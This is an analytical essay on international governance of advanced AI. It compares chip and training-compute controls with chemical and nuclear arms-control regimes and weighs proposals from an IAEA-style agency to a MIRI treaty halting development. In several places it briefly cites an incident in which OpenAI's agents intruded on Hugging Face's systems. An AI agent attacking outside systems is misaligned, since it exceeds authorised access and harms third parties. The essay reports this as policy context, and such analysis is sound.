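Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, that killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia joined it in pressing Syria to hand over its weapons (Infobae, *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad*, 2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships took them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

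Syrian forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Removing the declared stock could not have prevented the chlorine attacks, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical used to treat water. Inspectors also found gaps in the declaration, and by January 2026 an OPCW team had named those responsible for seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

The response was much weaker than the evidence. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria and in 2017 ended an earlier joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 without the Council's approval. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, the first time they had punished a member this way, but losing a vote mattered little to a government fighting to survive.

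Inspectors got full cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. By then Syria had settled only seven of the 26 outstanding questions about its original declaration. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and that inspectors found more suspected weapons equipment in November. Russia still disputes the findings against Assad's government and accuses the OPCW of politicising its work, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

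Chemical inspectors also have trouble with small laboratories, because a poisoner needs only a few grams, far too little for factory inspections to detect. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. The next year someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Britain accuses them of helping to develop Novichok and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies involvement in both cases.

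### Physical signals and ordinary research

Compliance is easiest to check when the forbidden act produces a signal detectable from abroad, as a nuclear explosion does unless it is very small or muffled. A chemical weapons factory produces no such signal, but it is a large site where inspectors can measure the materials. Weapons work in a biology laboratory is hardest to check because it can look exactly like medical research and may differ only in what the scientists intend.

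Training a frontier AI model has most in common with running a chemical plant. It requires many thousands of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can find the buildings. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or running advertising feeds. Someone would have to check what the chips are doing, and the developer would want to protect its secrets, as chemical companies did. A smaller training run, or one spread over many sites, would be harder to find.

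AI use is more like the chlorine problem. The same model can help one person repair software and another attack it, and someone who has copied an open model can run it on privately owned machines. Harmful use may leave evidence with the victim, as the intrusion at Hugging Face did, but only after the damage is done. Very large-scale use is easier to notice because it needs data centres too.

AI research most resembles biology. A researcher looking for a more efficient training method does much the same work whether the method will be used for a medical model or a forbidden one, and can share the idea in a conversation. Large experiments still need many chips, which gives inspectors something to look for that they lack in biology. But a better method may make it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer chips, so undetected research could make a limit on training harder to enforce. Developers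 asked to show inspectors their research code would probably raise the same objection that drug companies raised in 2001, because their methods are much of what they have to sell.

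## Which international bodies have been proposed for advanced AI?

Most people who propose an international body for AI start from one that already exists, such as the IAEA, CERN or the United Nations' climate panel. These bodies do very different work, so two people who both ask for an international AI agency may want quite different things. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, therefore began with the work that needs doing. They listed eight functions, from supporting safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and grouped them into four model institutions:

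| Model | What it would do | Existing bodies it resembles | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin science, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization | Persuading states to join, keeping up with the technology |
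| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Misuse, lack of infrastructure and training |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computers and models they need for safety research | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Getting access to models, drawing researchers away from developers |

The climate panel assesses what existing research supports and does no research of its own. A commission that did the same for AI could help with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a developer that fears catastrophe cannot count on a rival to wait if the rival thinks the danger is small. If both accepted the same estimate, each would know that the other had a reason to wait. But climate scientists have long temperature records, and a commission on superintelligence would have nothing similar. Independent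 members would also be hard to find. Five of the eleven people who wrote the paper worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor.

The collaborative would revive Eisenhower's bargain, in which states accept rules in return for technology. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that a share in the benefits might persuade states to join a stricter regime. The danger is that members could use the technology for weapons, as India did when it made bomb plutonium in a reactor supplied for peaceful use. An AI body could reduce this danger by keeping the model on its own computers and letting members send in requests, so that no one received a copy.

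Neither body could make a leading developer wait. Ho and colleagues thought only two functions, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, would clearly help with rivalry between states. Both belong to the governance organisation. In 2023 they found little international oversight or certification of AI. The main control on inputs came from one side of the rivalry, as American, Japanese and Dutch export rules kept certain chips and chip-making machines from China.

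### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) describes how such a governance organisation might grow through four institutions, each of which makes the next easier to build.

Belfield starts with national law, under which a government would set a threshold in FLOP and apply extra rules only to training runs above it. The figure most often used in 2024 was 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level in the EU's AI Act. He would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, when someone may already have stolen it. The size of the run is a rough substitute that a regulator can know in advance. He expects few companies to cross the threshold, and each to do so only once or twice a year.

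A company above the threshold would first have to tell the government about its plans. Later it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators already write. Eventually it might need approval to start the run. The regulator could also refuse to allow the release of the finished model, or demand more tests or safeguards.

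Between those two decisions, the government would check that the company was protecting the model from theft and not training another in secret. The research organisation RAND grades security on five levels, and in 2024 no AI company had reached the third, which would probably be enough to keep out criminal gangs. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how large data centres were using their chips. They might also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip did not return a solution in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the company could keep its work secret.

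The International AI Agency would come next. It would harmonise these national systems and monitor whether each met the agency's standards. It would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in its last phase. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test models. Like the IAEA, it would both promote and police the technology.

States would enforce the standards through a Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's proposed counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would track the chip from owner to owner and make random checks. Later chips might contain hardware that reports their location. A state could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation.

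Finally, the United States and its allies would pool their frontier training in a public-private partnership at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or a project run by one government.

| Institution | Who checks | What they check | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Regulators and auditors | A company's training plans, security, chip use and test results | The company may not gather enough chips for a frontier run |
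| International AI Agency | The agency's staff | National rules, later some data centres | The state is not certified |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Auditors using a chip registry | Who holds each advanced chip | No imports of advanced chips |
| Allied partnership | Participating governments | Their own joint project | No share in the project or its chips |

The penalty would be severe for most countries, because those without a chip industry would lose the means to train frontier models and, as their machines aged, to run them on a large scale. But it would put less pressure on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips, and cutting off the United States would depend on Taiwan, which relies on American protection. China is already under export controls, makes some chips itself and smuggles others. The agreement would mainly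 have to offer China chips in return for inspection, and an American government that wanted to preserve its lead might be unwilling to do that.

The timetable makes this harder, because agreements with adversaries come in the fifth and last phase of Belfield's plan for the partnership, after the allies have scaled up their project and absorbed the remaining ones. The Soviet Union rejected a similar sequence in 1946. Merging the American projects would reduce racing between companies, but it could also increase enmity, which leads teams to cut safety work in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

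National regulators would also keep the power to refuse a training run. The agency could withhold its certificate from a country, but it could not stop a run that the country's government approved. Belfield admits that building all this could take decades, though he thought in 2024 that governments had taken the first steps. One was an American executive order that required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

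### A "CERN for AI"

In a joint laboratory, states would work on AI together instead of inspecting each other. People use the name "CERN for AI" for two proposals, one for open safety research and the other for a laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build the most advanced systems.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, mainly examines the open version. Such a laboratory would have its own data centres and produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as tests of a model's reliability, auditing tools and data for measuring bias. It could compare models from several developers, which no single company can do. It might also attract researchers who want to work on safety without joining a technology company. Supporters of the idea include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the machine-learning researcher Holger Hoos, who imagines the laboratory as a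 "beacon" for talent from around the world.

The laboratory would probably not build the most capable systems itself, so it would need companies' permission to study their models and training data. METR and Redwood had this problem after the Hugging Face incident, when their agreement with OpenAI limited what they could examine. A law could force companies to share their models, but copying them to another site would add a place they could be stolen from. Ho and colleagues also doubt that safety improves if good researchers leave the developers, where they can see problems early.

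Money would be less of an obstacle for an international AI laboratory than it was in physics. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, whereas an AI laboratory can add computer chips in stages. It would still have to compete with some of the world's richest companies for scarce chips.

CERN began under unusually favourable conditions. After the Second World War, European governments wanted to rebuild their science, and an accelerator cost more than any one of them could easily afford. Niels Bohr, who had earlier tried to persuade Churchill to share control of atomic energy, was among the physicists who lobbied for the laboratory. They wanted to do basic research, and no company was selling its results. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. Neither of the main rivals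 of the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, was a founding member, so CERN did not have to settle a dispute between them.

AI companies, by contrast, already have the money, and their results have commercial and military value from the start. The two leading countries, the United States and China, are each other's main competitors. Politics has affected even CERN, whose council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. These differences are a smaller obstacle for a modest safety laboratory, which could begin with a few friendly countries, than for one meant to bring the United States and China together.

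An exclusive multinational laboratory would deal with racing more directly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes one that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid such work everywhere else and share the benefits. If everyone complied, the laboratory would have no rival to overtake it and could wait as long as it liked.

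But a body with a monopoly on advanced AI would have to judge the safety of its own work, as CERN did. It would need outside reviewers with the power to stop it, and its member governments would be waiting for the profits and the military advantage.

### Non-proliferation, verification or monopoly

Political scientists have also asked what kinds of regime powerful states have accepted. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that companies' own rules fail when a company gains more from breaking them than from keeping a good reputation. They say national rules can work well for how people use AI, but a government that fears falling behind may weaken its rules on development. They then consider three international options.

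Under non-proliferation, the states that have advanced AI would keep it, agree on some norms for its use and prevent others from getting it. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the only multilateral arrangement for a powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent, and think it may have to be the foundation of any AI regime. Non-proliferation would do little to slow the leading states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads, and an AI version could leave the United States and China racing each other.

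Under verification, every state would accept limits on development, and either other states or an international body would check compliance. This would restrain the leading states too, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Twentieth-century treaties mostly fit this claim. The United States gave up germ weapons partly because it thought they had little military use, and the 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests.

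Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the IAEA's intrusive inspections fall mainly on regional powers. The United States and the Soviet Union did admit each other's inspectors to missile sites from 1988, but those inspectors were counting weapons, which didn't make the weapons less effective. A software attack usually depends on a flaw that its target doesn't know about, so a state that shows inspectors its digital weapons may make them useless. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more hopeful in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China cooperate.

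An international monopoly would need less intrusive checking, for the reason the American consultants gave in 1946: any such work outside it would be a violation. But states would have to give up some sovereignty and hand over a technology they expect to matter for their wealth and defence. A monopoly could also arise without any agreement, if one country or company got so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is not unlikely and find it the most ethically worrying outcome.

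They conclude that it is too soon to say which regime is most feasible, but their comparison shows a trade-off, because the option with the best precedent requires the least of the leaders. All three options assume that someone will keep developing advanced AI, whereas some draft agreements would halt development.

### A plan by American and Chinese experts

A more modest proposal borrows from nuclear arms control without creating any organisation. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out American and Chinese views on military AI. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

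Security experts from the US and China worry about automated systems making a mistake at high speed. For example, an American defensive system could detect suspicious activity and respond automatically, and a Chinese system could treat the response as an attack and retaliate. The two governments might have only minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered it. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wants added protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

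Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one both countries could use the phrase while allowing their machines different degrees of autonomy. His other request is for a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The hotline's usefulness would depend on how officials respond to calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions the existing crisis line because Chinese officials refused to take American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says Chinese officials cannot speak until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

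These proposals would extend the 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. They concern the use of AI and would not slow its development, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. The official channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September is similarly limited. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as confidence-building rather than arms control because it has no verification or enforcement. Such measures may still be the easiest to agree on. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find more room for agreement on questions that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other questions about either technology.

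### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of the comparison base their case mainly on chips. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips can also be numbered and counted, and frontier training needs huge numbers of them in one place. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a city of a million people uses.

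Chips are traceable in principle, but nobody has traced them well so far, as the wide range of smuggling estimates shows. Belfield's registry is meant to fix that, but it would have to start soon because inspectors would struggle to reconstruct the history of millions of chips already sold.

The comparison is weakest once a model exists. An inspector can discover a theft of uranium by measuring what is left, but stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place. The thief also avoids the expense of training, since running a single copy takes far fewer chips. Non-proliferation of AI therefore depends on guarding the model file, which is why Belfield's scheme includes security rules. Guarding the file does not stop the spread of a model that its developer has chosen to publish.

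The threshold also changes over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $100,000 in six. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, stays at roughly eight kilograms. An AI agency would have to monitor ever smaller data centres to stop a given capability from spreading, or accept that it could only delay the spread. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or ways to train one model across many sites, would weaken the case for the institutions he proposes.

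Emery-Xu and colleagues raise another difficulty. Specialists handle nuclear material, but billions of people will use AI every day. Banning the technology outright would be absurd, and a ban on only harmful uses is hard to check. This objection is strong against controls on ordinary models but weaker against controls on frontier training, which very few organisations can do.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to international oversight than people sometimes suppose. Inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories and have found ways to protect the factories' secrets. But the leading AI companies are much more important to their governments than a typical chemical plant is, and they can lobby against rules before the rules are adopted.

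The nuclear system is also a less attractive model than it was when Ho and Belfield wrote. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House notes that the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended that year without an agreed document. Governments that cannot renew their existing agreements may not be ready to copy them for AI, although they did get decades of use from those agreements.

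### Resilience instead of restriction

Other critics think non-proliferation is the wrong goal even if it can be enforced for a while. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restrictions will eventually fail, because knowledge of how to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost is falling. A society that relied on restrictions would then have no other defences ready. They argue that restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, where one mistake could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to damage, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and by strengthening ordinary defences against disease.

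The Hugging Face incident gives them some support. The intruding agents belonged to a leading American developer, which any licensing scheme would probably have approved, and better defences at either company might have stopped them. Chatham House likewise warns that some risks appear only when people use a model in a particular way, and national regulators are better placed than an international laboratory to handle those.

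Defences also don't require Chinese or American consent, so this approach is easier to start than any treaty. But defences take time to build. A hospital may need months to replace vulnerable software, and making and distributing a vaccine takes longer than downloading a new model. If AI abilities improve faster than the defences, governments that prefer resilience will also want AI development to slow down. The critics mainly reply that this is unlikely, because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

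## What would an agreement to slow or stop AI development contain?

In 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI began to doubt that defences could keep up with it and asked for a way to slow it down. They usually call this pacing, which means making models gain abilities more slowly without stopping development. Others want a halt that could last for decades, and four of them have drafted a treaty for one.

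### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. Competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had a way to slow frontier development as a whole. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

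The letter's signatories asked nothing of their own employers and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not call for a stop or a pause. This made the letter easy to sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed it. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

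Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". As in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the signers could ask for such pacing and keep racing without being hypocritical.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter far too mild. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Thezvi replies that stronger wording would have lost signatures, and that people can support building a brake before they agree on when to use it.

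### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down now so that work on preventing harm could catch up. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the three steps of his plan.

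Each frontier company would first give independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices, report incidents, and assess its models and how it trains them. This would be a large improvement, since METR and Redwood had received records covering a single week after the Hugging Face incident. But evaluators who can report a danger may still have no authority to stop a training run.

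Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development, though antitrust law could hinder this. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states where feasible, while recognising that these would be hard to verify. Companies could take the first step immediately, but the other two depend on limits that still have to be negotiated.

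Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, but the two governments that mattered most were not. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance.

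Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is a recipe for the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company he thinks is winning. Amodei has since moved towards legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for a law. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats the law's five main elements as a minimum. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

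### A treaty with numbers

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published the most detailed draft agreement to halt AI development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They start from the view, which they say many experts share, that future AI has about a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and they consider that risk unacceptable. They also think every country has to stop. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

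The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition open to all states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

The main rules limit the compute used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
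| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report beforehand and approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without a special exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal without a special exception |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it, and so would 50 to 100 other models that existed by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. They describe their figures as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

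Suppose an American company called Larkfield has 50,000 H100-equivalents in one data centre and another 24 chips in a laboratory across town. It has trained a chatbot with 10²⁶ FLOP and plans a successor ten times larger.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, the US government must register and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Larkfield keeps its data centre but has to admit inspectors. It moves the 24 chips to a monitored site and uses them remotely, because the rules forbid splitting them into two groups of 12. To move chips again, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

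The company also has to cancel its chatbot's successor, but it can keep selling access to the current chatbot and train it a little further. At the speed the draft assumes, the company's data centre could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours, so occasional visits from an inspector would not be enough.

Larkfield then decides to build a model that reads medical scans, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The company shows its code and training data to the technical body, and may use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both consent in writing at the site before the training run starts. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. If the model needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company can ask for an exception, which either government can veto.

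An official from a rival country could therefore stop an American company's training run. No institution described so far has had a veto that strong, and it's hard to imagine either government granting one without first being badly frightened.

### Research, outsiders and exit

If one of Larkfield's researchers came across a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, she would have to report it through a secure channel. If the technical body classed it as prohibited research, she could not develop, publish or teach it. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling. At the threefold yearly drop they cite, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. A single discovery can cut compute faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language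 models, saved about as much compute as two average years of progress.

The ban would also cover more efficient AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not make AI generally more capable. Governments would have to watch perhaps 5,000 researchers at the top companies. This is feasible, but someone with a new idea and an ordinary computer might escape notice.

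States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored chips in member countries. Members' easier access to chips would give other states a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

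A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to comply. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

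They don't expect governments to accept all this at once. In their illustration, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The two countries then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about large training runs and exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and the full agreement takes effect only in the fourth. Two more stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and its eventual use.

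The halt would end when the danger had passed. The likely conditions include years of proven success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough. Because the Executive Council needs consensus to amend the agreement, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after everyone else was satisfied, and the other could respond only by leaving.

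Events may already have weakened the draft. The halt was meant to come before AI could do much AI research itself, because after that point limits on training would not be enough and inspectors would also need to control what finished models were doing. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI self-improvement was "starting to happen". If he is right, Larkfield's old chatbot might help design its own successor, and letting the company run it freely would leave a serious gap in the agreement.

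### A ban on superintelligence itself

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more intelligent than its makers, and that a company that solved the problem could not stop a careless rival from going ahead. He earlier helped propose a single international laboratory for advanced AI.

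In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that do the same. These countries would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it. He thinks this is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space, but he expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. Writing after the Hugging Face incident, he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

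Miotti's proposed ban on superintelligence is easy to explain and leaves ordinary AI alone. Public figures as different as Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have called for such a ban. But a government cannot enforce it by waiting to see whether a model is superintelligent, since by then it may be too late. It needs a threshold that developers reach earlier. Under the MIRI draft, officials would presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Miotti's ban would need a similar rule and would lose much of its apparent simplicity.

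He also points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weak support for a prohibition because the countries with the largest arsenals were never subject to one.

### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and hurt industry and financial markets.

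Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt of several decades could lead to a very large number of deaths that AI could have prevented. The MIRI researchers reply that people could keep using today's models and build specialised medical ones. That would preserve some of the benefits, but nobody knows how much medical progress depends on more capable general models. People will probably still accept the loss if they believe the chance of extinction is 10%, but probably not if they believe it is one in a million.

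Critics may also worry that a repressive state would abuse the powers used to enforce the agreement. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored sites, interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might give between one and ten people unmatched power. But they also think developers are unlikely to make superintelligence obedient in time, so this is not the danger they consider most likely, and their reply is strongest for readers who are more optimistic about control. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting to limit abuse, but these would be hard to enforce inside a dictatorship. Other member states would also have to follow rules that only the United States and China could change.

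The American lead would not disappear overnight, since companies would keep their chips and existing models, but they would lose the chance to extend it. The draft would also approve chip sales between members by default, so China could buy chips that American export rules now deny it. Washington could still block sales of chip-making machines, which need the Executive Council's consent. Supporters can point out that the authors estimate the lead at only about six months, but that won't persuade an official who expects those six months to decide which country gets superintelligence first.

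Leaks are harder to prevent than the draft suggests. Inspectors would examine code and data under supervision and could not take away storage devices. However, another article requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. If a Chinese inspector can read Larkfield's training code, promises of confidentiality may not reassure the company much. Limiting the medium-sized runs to methods on an approved list would help, because fewer of those runs would contain valuable secrets.

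The paper also raises concerns about covert state projects and acknowledges that nobody can predict how well the safeguards would work. It says intelligence agencies would probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents but might or might not find sites with 1,000. On the paper's assumptions about speed, a hidden site with 1,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. It would need more than three years to match Larkfield's 10²⁶, and an employee might reveal the project in that time. A secret project would therefore have to be large or slow unless it found a much better method. How inspectors would look for one is a separate and difficult problem.

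A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability once it ended. If factories kept making chips while the agreement limited training, the first training run after the halt could be far larger than any before it. If the stock of chips had tripled and leaked research had made each operation three times as useful, developers could make a ninefold jump in effective computing power at once, with no experience of the models in between. The draft reduces this danger by restricting research on algorithms and chips and by letting the council cap yearly chip production. A monitored international project could then increase capability gradually. These measures would not help if the agreement collapsed suddenly and every member started racing with the chips it had. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, but the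 draft does not require this because its authors decided that losing existing AI would be too great a sacrifice.

### Sanctions and force

A state that suspected a violation would first ask the accused state for an explanation, which would be due within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, order the offender to give up chips or call for sanctions. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block a decision against themselves, including an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection of an accused country goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

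Export controls are a credible threat against most countries but less so against China, which is also true of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. They also don't affect chips a country already has. Sanctions take time to hurt, and they failed against North Korea, whose government thought its survival was at stake.

As a last resort, members could use force, even against states that never joined the agreement. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The member using force would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and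 lawyers disagree about how long before an attack a state may act.

The precedents cited for using force include the 2010 Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An air strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so each country would have good reason to doubt the other's threat to attack. Threats against a weaker state are more credible, but force is also easier to abuse in such cases. The draft forbids using force to seize territory or overthrow a government. The council would judge whether an attack was justified, but a council member that carried out an attack could veto a finding against itself.

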